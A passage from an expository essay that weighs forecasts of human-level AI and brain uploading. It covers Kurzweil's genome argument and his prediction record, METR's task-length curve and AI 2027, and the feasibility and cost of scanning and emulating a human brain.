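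Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, give three reasons why a genome is not a blueprint. Genes do not correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. A blueprint shows the finished object and usually leaves out how to build it. It also fixes the details, whereas genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still differ. Mitchell and Cheney instead compare the genome to the compressed code inside an image-generating network, which produces a new image of a horse each time rather than a copy of an old one.

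Kurzweil had not really claimed otherwise. In the Edge discussion, he described the genome as specifying processes that begin randomly and then organise themselves. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that both men agreed nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. They disagreed about whether the genome's size limits the brain's complexity.

Information theory has a precise version of that question. The algorithmic complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A process can't produce something more complex than everything that goes into it, so, roughly,

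K(adult brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg cell and chemistry) + K(chance events) + K(experience)

Kurzweil's estimate concerns the first term. The neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin make a similar argument in *Comments and General Discussion* (DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues, 2016). They calculated that a record of every connection in a hundred human brains over their lifetimes would fill about 10<sup>25</sup> bytes, whereas the genetic information that builds a whole animal fills roughly one gigabyte. They concluded that most of the record would be redundant and that researchers should look for the rules by which the wiring builds itself.

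Myers replied to this line of argument that counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how little information it takes to make Microsoft Word. The comparison is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his. Programmers add Word from outside, as experience adds memories to a brain, so the chip doesn't limit how much information Word contains. The limit still applies to whatever the genome and the egg produce without outside information.

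Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that the human genome holds about 10<sup>9</sup> bits and that an explicit list of the cortex's connections would need at least 10<sup>15</sup>. To test how well a short code can specify a network, they first trained an artificial network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 98 percent accuracy. They then trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to generate the first one's connection strengths from labels attached to each pair of neurons. A network with the generated connections scored 94 percent before any training of its own. When they shuffled those connections, the network did no better than chance.

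So a short code can specify a working network, as Kurzweil's argument requires. But Shuvaev and colleagues found the code by repeatedly training the large network and compressing the result, and the code's shortness did not make it easier to find. There are 2<sup>200,000,000</sup> programs of 25 million bytes, and knowing the size of the right one does not help anyone find it. The genome also works only with the chemistry that reads it. The laws of chemistry may take little space to write down, but computing their effects takes a great deal of processing. Kurzweil was therefore right that the brain's inherited design contains far less information than its wiring, but this gave him no grounds for expecting anyone to understand it within twenty years.

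### Intelligence without a theory of the brain

AI reached high ability by the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, which seemed the least developed in 2011. A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, set at random. A training program has it predict the next word of a text, measures the error and nudges each number in the direction that reduces the error. After training on trillions of words, the model can write essays and programs. Engineers wrote the training program without needing to know how people think, and they still can't fully explain how the finished model works.

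This refutes the premise that human-level software must wait for a science of cognition, or at least shows that AI can advance very far without one. The complexity brake, which Allen and Greaves also applied to AI research, slows people who have to understand each part of a system before they can build it. A learning procedure removes the need for most of that work.

Kurzweil also misjudged how AI would be developed. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 most computing would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms, a bold forecast that was roughly right about neural networks. But he expected engineers to design those networks from what brain scans had revealed. Artificial neurons take their name and basic idea from biology, and some designs borrowed from early studies of vision, but the improvements behind today's language models came mostly from experiments on computers. By the mid-2020s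 there was still no working model of the whole human brain to copy, although Kurzweil had forecast one and the neuroscientist Henry Markram had promised one.

Kurzweil's genome argument looks better here than it did against Myers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A program that defines and trains such a network can fit in a few thousand lines. A compact design can therefore become highly capable if it learns from enough data. Kurzweil made a similar point to Allen, saying that experience adds a great deal of information to a brain but that AI systems can learn too.

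Protein folding followed the same pattern. Myers complained in 2010 that biologists could not even predict a protein's shape from its sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020 by learning from known structures, without a new theory of folding. Myers also correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions.

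Learning from data is much less of a shortcut for uploading, because an upload has to match one particular brain, while a company building AI can use any of the many networks that perform the same task. *Lost in translation* argues that the genome holds too little information for much of the brain's functional architecture to be the same from person to person. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) adds that chance in development and the environment vary the wiring in ways that nobody could predict from the genome. Myers wrote that the cortex's pyramidal neurons share a recognisable form but are each as unique as a snowflake. The genome argument cannot help recover these differences, because it concerns what brains have in common.

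Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied for the transhumanists that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same argument, and it is correct about the brain as a whole. But someone who copies a system part by part must still know what each part does, and the complexity brake could apply to the parts. If every closer look at neurons reveals another kind of variation that affects their behaviour, the list of things to scan and model keeps growing. AI may speed up that research, as AlphaFold did for protein structures, but the research would have to outpace the growth of the list.

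### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions, which is to his credit, and has graded many of them himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent success rate that his admirers often quote.

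In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) instead had volunteers grade the same book's forecasts for 2009. He split the forecasts into 172 statements, which nine people graded on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, graded them separately. In 2020, 34 volunteers used the same scale to grade 105 statements about 2019 from the book.

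| Predictions | Graded by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2%, with 12% partially correct |
| 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 172 for 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | about 24% | about 65% |

Much of the difference comes from how generously the graders read the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted music players and cameras as computers. He counted his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye because they existed in small numbers and he had not said how many there would be. He also counted predictions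 as essentially correct if he expected them to come true within a few years, reasoning that the book made its forecasts by decade.

The volunteers may have been too strict. Some probably didn't know about products that already existed, and a vague statement tends to look false to a sceptic. Splitting the text into statements also affects the score, since one mistaken idea can make several statements that depend on it false. On the 2019 list, the volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they judged false. Most of these were about virtual reality so convincing that people would often prefer it to meeting in person.

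A percentage is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The volunteers rated Kurzweil most accurate on his prediction that a human underclass would still exist in 2019, which required no theory of technology. Armstrong considers even 30 percent far better than chance, because most of the statements were specific and could have been wrong in many ways. That seems fair, but nobody collected the same number of forecasts from other people in 1999, so we can't tell whether Kurzweil's law made him more accurate than a well-informed engineer. Two of his false predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, came true for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic.

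The programmer Dan Luu graded a different set of Kurzweil's predictions, the Wikipedia list that a popular article had cited for the 86 percent figure, and found 7 percent accurate. He traces many of the failures to Kurzweil's habit of rounding up. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The actual rise was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil has since moved the predicted date from 2011 to 2029.

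The scores therefore do not support the idea that accelerating returns make the future predictable in every field. They fit a weaker pattern that one reader of Armstrong's results noticed, in which Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did considerably better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation did arrive, though later than he predicted.

### The bet on the Turing test

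In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, on strict terms they agreed in advance. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that people learn from having bodies, emotions and a shared world, and that a machine without these would reveal that it was a machine.

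*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out rules that are much more demanding than those of the usual demonstrations. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people who are trying to show that they are human. To win, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is a person. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the three people.

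Shorter tests have produced several announcements of success. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London said that a program had passed, but Kurzweil declined to claim victory. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as a particular kind of young person, they picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 did pass the test Turing described, but judges can probe much further in two hours than in five minutes.

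The bet is still open. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can decide the winner. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put Kurzweil's chances at 85 percent, and AI has improved greatly since then. His main risk may now be that nobody builds a system to pose as a person and hide its abilities for two hours, since AI companies train their models to be open about being AI and to answer faster and more fully than any person would.

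### METR's curve

Since 2025, the most quoted curve in AI forecasting has been METR's measure of task length, mentioned in the previous section. METR fits each AI system's results on software tasks with a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where P is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 1, the length at which the system succeeds 80 percent of the time is only a quarter of h, so the headline figure describes tasks that the system fails as often as not.

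In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model it tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which produced the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used. The old collection had given 165 days for the same period. The choice of starting year affects the doubling time even more than the choice of tasks. Over three years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 36, while a doubling time of 131 days multiplies it by about 330.

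METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that interval is about sixteen times the bottom, a gap of four doublings, or about seventeen months of progress at the faster rate. The interval is wide because only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, so a few successes or failures change the estimate a lot. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is longer than this collection measures well.

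Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real jobs. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually check the answer, whereas an employee has to work out what a colleague wants and fit the work into an existing project. When METR tested this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of 18 tasks taken from real software projects, but none of it was good enough to use unchanged. This objection concerns the level of the curve more than its slope. Even if real jobs are harder by a constant factor of 30, the curve reaches them only about five doublings later, which is less than two years at the recent rate. If the gap widens as tasks get longer, the delay is larger, and METR's data can't rule that out.

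Within a year, progress was faster than METR's original trend, an exponential that had fit six years of data well. Continuing that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about three hours for a model released in February 2026, half the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is the best-known recent forecast of an intelligence explosion. It is a month-by-month story in which AI automates programming in early 2027, speeds up AI research and produces superintelligence by the end of that year. Its authors called 2027 the most likely year rather than their median estimate, and Kokotajlo's own median was 2028.

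One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's curve. In its faster version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together, however many there are, fit into

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This is hyperbolic growth, like von Foerster's population formula. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that with such a curve, the data on current AI had little influence on the forecast date, which came mainly from the assumed 10 percent. Even a model that could handle only one-second tasks today would reach every possible task length within 45 months. Titotal also found that the curve, run backwards, did not fit METR's past measurements. The AI 2027 forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but still argued that doublings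 should get faster, because a system that can do a year-long project may need few new skills for a two-year one.

They have since moved their dates both later and earlier. At the end of December 2025 they released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their old one did. In February 2026 they graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. If progress kept to that speed throughout, the events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen in mid-2029. In April, after a run of strong new AI models, Kokotajlo moved his date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

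Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, and Kurzweil, who has kept to 2029 and 2045 for decades, does this much less. But shifts of a year and a half in four months show that the evidence only loosely constrains the date. The scenario's main events are still in the future, so nobody can yet say it was wrong.

### The results of 2026

AI advanced very fast in 2026. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the same results, the model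 scored 95.8 percent on the foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 percent on that test in May 2025.

Mathematics changed as quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026, LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. By the same count, that was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

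These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI was far from human ability and improving slowly, which Allen and Greaves held in 2011 and many others held much later. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted when they would come. On djbinder's count, fewer than 32 of the top problems were solved in the 34 years to 2025, less than one a year, so someone extrapolating that record would have expected at most about half a problem in six months. Test scores are no better a guide. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so it follows some kind of S-curve, and nobody can tell from a score under 1 percent when the steep part will begin. Designers also build each new test out of whatever current models fail at, so scores are bound to start low.

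The written forecasts missed in both directions. METR's first trend was too slow, and *AI 2027* was too fast for its first year. Modis expected his next milestone ten years later than the date he eventually gave to AI. Kurzweil's formula now overestimates computing per dollar by a factor of a hundred or more. Yet his date of 2029 for human-level AI, which seemed wildly early to most researchers when he chose it, may turn out to be about right or even late. If so, AI will have reached human level on hardware far behind his curve, because companies spent vastly more on it than he assumed and because networks learned from text what he expected engineers to learn from the brain.

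## Can a human brain be scanned in enough detail?

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for emulating a brain begins with a scan detailed enough to trace every nerve fibre to every synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers therefore want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, no more than 10 to 20 nanometres across. Microscopes already reach this resolution in small pieces of dead tissue. A human brain is about 1.2 litres in volume, more than a million times the size of the largest human sample imaged this way so far.

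### How researchers map a brain

The first step is chemical fixation. Researchers pump a fixative such as glutaraldehyde through an anaesthetised animal's blood vessels, which kills it. The fixative links proteins together, so the tissue keeps its shape and stops decaying. Researchers then remove the brain and usually soak it in heavy metals such as osmium, which bind to cell membranes and make them visible under an electron microscope. These stains spread slowly, so researchers have to cut anything much thicker than a millimetre into slabs before staining it, which is harder to do cleanly with a larger brain.

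An electron microscope can image only a very thin layer, so a diamond knife cuts the sample into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and the microscope images each one. Alternatively, the microscope images the surface of the sample, a knife or a beam of ions removes a thin layer, and the process repeats. Both methods irreversibly destroy the brain.

Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges the tissue before imaging it. Researchers fill the tissue with a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, but after a sixteenfold expansion that distance corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original tissue. In 2025 a method called LICONN used expansion to trace neurons in mouse cortex with a standard microscope. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, which is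 less than a tenth as fast as the best electron microscopes. But LICONN also shows where particular proteins are, which electron microscopy mostly cannot do.

Software then aligns the images and follows each neuron from one image to the next. With one image every 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software had a one-in-100,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it would trace a one-millimetre axon correctly about 61 percent of the time and a ten-centimetre axon practically never. Human proofreaders rejoin neurons that the software has split and separate those it has merged. In 2023, proofreading made up more than 95 percent of the cost of large electron-microscopy projects.

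E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make tracing more tolerant of errors. It gives neurons random combinations of 18 proteins, which act as barcodes, so software can recognise the same neuron on both sides of a damaged section. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with single-colour labelling.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) leaves the brain intact, but it is far too coarse. The physicist Richard Jones puts its resolution at around a millimetre in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. An MRI scanner locates hydrogen nuclei with a magnetic field that varies from place to place. For finer detail, the field must vary more steeply, which is hard to sustain across a whole head.

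The signal would also be too weak. A cube of water 10 nanometres across contains about 67,000 hydrogen nuclei. The signal comes from the excess of nuclei aligned with the scanner's magnetic field over those aligned against it. In a 3-tesla hospital scanner, this excess is only about ten in a million, so the cube would contribute less than one nucleus on average. The excess grows only in proportion to the field's strength, so stronger magnets cannot raise the signal enough.

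### What researchers have mapped so far

| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, nervous system | 302 | Complete in 1986, with about ten more since |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | Complete in 2024 |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | About 166,700 | Complete in 2025 |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | About 100,000 | Traced by software, with proofreading under way in 2025 |
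| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million synapses detected by software, about 1,700 axons proofread |
| Human cortex, 1.05 mm³ | About 16,000 | 150 million synapses detected by software, 104 neurons proofread |

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge traced the worm's neurons by hand, combining images from several worms. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images needed to map the female fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of a single animal. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* points out that biologists can now compare the two sexes neuron by neuron.

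It took almost forty years to go from mapping the worm's nervous system to mapping that of the fly, which has about 460 times as many neurons. A mouse has about 500 times as many as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Brain volume grows faster than the number of neurons, because mammals have larger neurons with longer fibres. Compared with a fly's brain, a mouse's has about 10,000 times the volume and a human's about 30 million times.

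### Scaling up to a human brain

The human sample, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy, produced 1.4 petabytes of data (1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes). A brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would produce

(1,200,000 / 1.05) × 1.4 petabytes ≈ 1.6 million petabytes

or 1.6 zettabytes, about a tenth of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by assuming 10-nanometre voxels with two bytes each. The project's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives half as much, which is what one byte per voxel would produce. Compression makes this manageable. One program shrinks electron-microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would bring 1.6 zettabytes down to about 12 exabytes (12 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes). The largest technology companies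 can store that much.

Taking the images is harder. The best electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record up to 200 million voxels per second. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, a mouse brain has 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels, so twenty microscopes would need four years to image it. A human brain has 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels, which would take one microscope 190,000 years, or 19,000 microscopes ten years. Using 20-nanometre voxels would cut the time to an eighth, but the tracing software would lose track of the thinnest axons more often.

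X-ray imaging is much faster. SYNAPSE, a consortium of laboratories in Asia and Australia, has reached a cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take a little over two years. But the consortium is aiming for a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is fine enough to show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses.

Proofreading a neuron in the human sample took experts more than three and a half hours. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. This estimate is too low, because most axons in the sample leave it after a short distance, and the experts didn't have to trace them any further.

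*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page overview with the same title as the web summary, uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The table shows how far costs would have to fall to meet the human budget. In each of the first two rows, the reduced cost would still use the whole budget.

| Item | Cost for a human brain at current rates | Reduction needed |
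|---|---|---|
| Imaging at 10 nanometres, at $1,000 to $5,000 per microscope-hour | $1.7 to $8.3 trillion | 17 to 83 times |
| Proofreading, at 3.5 hours per neuron and $10 an hour | $3 trillion | 30 times |
| Complete map, at $100 per neuron | $8.6 trillion | 86 times |

The figure of $100 per neuron comes from recent work on larval zebrafish. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, so the cost has fallen 165-fold in 39 years, halving about every five years. At that rate, it would reach the budget for a human brain, about $1.16 per neuron, around 2060. The overview's projection of about $1 by 2030 would require the cost to halve every nine months.

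AI could reduce proofreading that fast. Google researchers reported in 2025 that their PATHFINDER system sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. If it worked as well on human tissue, it would more than achieve the reduction in the table. AI has improved a great deal since then, and proofreading needs no new laboratory equipment.

Imaging is less likely to keep up, because people have to build and run the microscopes. The zebrafish figure also understates the cost of imaging a human brain, since a larval zebrafish has about 800 cubic micrometres of brain per neuron and a human has about 14,000. At the same price per unit of volume, imaging would cost about 17 times as much per neuron for a human as for a larval zebrafish.

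A mouse connectome looks achievable without a breakthrough. Its budget is about $14 per neuron, a sevenfold reduction, and 40 to 50 of the best microscopes could image the whole brain in five years. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. One, a $33 million project led from Harvard, seems to have lost support when the US National Institutes of Health changed its priorities in 2025, though the work appears to be continuing. A human connectome is possible in principle but will not be feasible until imaging becomes many times cheaper.

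### What the scan leaves out

Jones thinks researchers will probably map all the connections in a human brain within decades. But he argues that the map will lack "the difference between a live brain and a dead lump of meat". It won't include the voltages across the cell membranes at the moment of death, the ion gradients (differences in the concentration of charged atoms that neurons use to produce spikes), or what the molecules were doing.

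Supporters of uploading reasonably argue that a scan need not record the voltages and gradients, because long-term memory survives when the brain's electrical activity stops. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient below 20 °C and stop the circulation for about half an hour. Recordings from the scalp go flat, yet patients who recover well still remember their lives. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco trained *C. elegans* worms to respond to a smell, cooled them in liquid nitrogen, and found that the revived worms still responded to it. Living neurons also rebuild their ion gradients with molecular pumps that work in much the same way in everyone, so an emulation could start from typical resting values. It would lose whatever the person was thinking during the scan, as a concussed patient may forget the last few minutes.

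This reply does not show that a scan can ignore the brain's molecules, because a cooled brain keeps them. If a memory depends on how many receptors a synapse has, or on chemical changes to its proteins, a scan that records only shapes could miss it. Jones thinks a faithful model would need these molecular details throughout the brain.

Molecular labelling is improving. LICONN can distinguish synapses that excite the receiving neuron from those that inhibit it, and can reveal gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections about 2 nanometres wide that electron microscopes often miss. Another group has imaged more than 20 kinds of protein in one piece of mouse brain. But synapses contain over a thousand kinds, and nobody has labelled even 20 across a whole mammalian brain at the resolution needed to trace neurons. Some antibodies bind to a protein only when it is in a particular chemical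 state, so labelling could record states as well as positions. The fixative would have to reach the tissue quickly, though, because many of these states change within minutes of death.

### Preserving brains for a later scan

People who will die before anyone can scan a human brain in enough detail might hope to have theirs preserved until then. Ordinary freezing fills the tissue with ice crystals that tear it. Cryonics companies replace much of the water with antifreeze, but this draws water out of the cells and shrinks the brain so much that it is hard to tell whether the synapses have survived.

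In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy, of the California company 21st Century Medicine, described a way around this called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. They fixed the brain with glutaraldehyde, which holds its structure in place. They then slowly added antifreeze and cooled the brain to −135 °C, where it became a glass-like solid without forming ice. At that temperature chemical reactions practically stop, so the brain should keep for centuries. The glutaraldehyde makes biological revival impossible with any known technique, so the method suits only people who would accept being scanned instead.

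The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, offered prizes for preserving a whole brain well enough to trace its connections. It awarded them for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after its judges examined electron-microscope images from many parts of the brains. The images showed intact membranes and synapses that a person could follow. The judges did not trace a whole brain or test whether the molecules that store memories had survived.

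The prize-winning animals were also under anaesthetic when the fixative reached them. Within minutes of an ordinary death, cells start to break down and small blood vessels become blocked, so the fixative may not reach the whole brain. Nectome, a company McIntyre co-founded, therefore planned to preserve terminally ill people at the moment of death, under laws that allow doctor-assisted death. In 2018 it was taking refundable $10,000 deposits for a future service, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a research collaboration with it after the plan became public.

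Most recently, Al Bayan's *تجربة ناجحة لحفظ الدماغ من التلف بعد الوفاة* (June 2026) reported that an American company had announced preserving a brain's fine structure after death, and that scientists were debating the result. This would be a real advance if it worked throughout the brain, but an announcement is weaker evidence than the images of the rabbit and pig brains, which outside judges inspected.

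Neuroscientists disagree about whether a well-preserved brain could be emulated. In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that someone could, in theory, build an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. The median answer was about 40 percent.

### Could tiny robots scan a living brain?

Kurzweil proposes scanning the brain without killing the person. Billions of robots, each smaller than a blood cell, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record the neurons at close range. They could also capture the brain's momentary state, which a scan of dead tissue leaves out.

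The robots would probably follow the designs of the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who envision rigid machines of diamond-like carbon, with gears and motors. Their work builds on that of the engineer Eric Drexler. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* recounts his argument that cells already contain precise molecular machines, even though these evolved through chance and from soft materials only, so engineers who can choose the best materials should do better.

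Jones replies in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* that machines of this size would face unfamiliar physics. Water molecules would constantly bombard a robot a micrometre across, causing the random jiggling called Brownian motion. The standard formula gives a drift of about 36 nanometres in a millisecond and about a micrometre in a second, so a free-floating robot could not hold still long enough to map a synapse. Viscosity would also halt the robot almost instantly when it stopped propelling itself, and surface forces would make things stick to it.

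Jones answered Freitas and Merkle's defence point by point in Soft Machines' *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*. They say engineers can coat a surface so that proteins don't stick to it. Jones agrees that such coatings work well in the laboratory, but says they work much less well in the body, where the immune system soon clears drug capsules that use them. Freitas and Merkle also say the gears would sit inside sealed housings. Jones answers that a computer chip can be completely sealed because only electrical signals go in and out, but these robots would exchange molecules with their surroundings, so they would need a port that lets in only the right ones. He had seen no convincing design for such a port.

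They also say that stiff surfaces slide past each other with almost no friction if their atoms do not line up. Jones accepts the effect but points out that diamond parts a few nanometres across are floppy, so some of the energy driving them could be lost as heat.

Supporters can fairly point out that thermal jiggling does not rule out precise work. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* notes that scanning-probe microscopes already position their tips to within an atom at room temperature. But those tips are attached to heavy, rigid instruments, and a robot would have to anchor itself to living cells that are moving.

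Robots in the brain's capillaries would also be too far from many synapses to see details of 50 nanometres with light. The capillaries are about 40 micrometres apart, so many synapses are 10 or 20 micrometres from the nearest one. To get closer, a robot would have to leave the capillary, but the gaps between brain cells are only tens of nanometres wide. A robot a micrometre across would have to push the cells apart or send out very fine probes.

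Power also limits what the robots could do. The brain gives off about 20 watts, so suppose it could safely tolerate 2 more. Each of ten billion robots could then use 0.2 billionths of a watt, enough for about 800 operations per second at the efficiency of NVIDIA's B300 chip. Each robot would have to cover about 10<sup>11</sup> voxels, so even one operation per voxel would take almost five years. Circuits close to the practical limit for ordinary chips would be about 4,000 times as efficient and could do it in about ten hours. A real scan would need many more operations, as well as energy for moving and for sending the data out. Power therefore rules out robots with today's electronics, but perhaps not robots with far more efficient electronics.

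Jones also checked the research Kurzweil cited for a related prediction, that such robots would provide fully convincing virtual reality by 2030. Kurzweil wrote that scientists at the Max Planck Institute had made transistors that communicate with neurons without touching them. In the paper he cited, the neurons had grown directly on the transistors in a flat dish. He cited a second paper as evidence of communication between neurons and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. In that study, researchers had only attached the dots to the cells, and they suggested that future devices might control neurons.

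The dispute is more about feasibility than possibility. In 2008, the contents page of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* said that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", according to Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*. The article itself, by Jones, said only that they would be "more bio than bot". Jones has written that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility". In a passage quoted by IEET, he also accepts that living cells prove machines can manipulate matter precisely at the molecular scale.

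But cells show only that some molecular machines work, and none of those machines maps a brain. Freitas and Merkle replied to Jones that nobody had yet done intense research on diamond machines because the money was only beginning to arrive. If they were right, the lack of research is also a reason not to predict when such machines will exist. Nobody has built a robot of this kind, and researchers have since built molecular machines mostly from DNA and protein, which is much closer to Jones's approach than to Drexler's. For now, the only known ways to record every synapse in a brain require killing it and then either cutting it up or swelling it in a gel.

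## Is a wiring diagram enough to reproduce what a brain does?

A connectome is a static map. To turn it into a running emulation, a modeller must also know how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits, how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and how all of this changes with experience. Supporters of uploading hope that researchers can work most of this out from the scan, using rules learned from other brains. Critics reply that the same wiring can do many different things.

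### What a connectome leaves open

Electron-microscope images show which neurons are connected and how many synapses connect them. Modellers usually treat the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of the connection, but it is only a rough guide. Whether the connection excites or inhibits depends on which chemicals the first neuron releases and which receptors the second one has. Randi, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) that many neurons in mammals release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals, so the net effect has to be measured.

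Some signals bypass the wiring. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole groups of neurons respond. Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, can drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. A wiring diagram doesn't show either kind of signal. Electron microscopes also miss many gap junctions.

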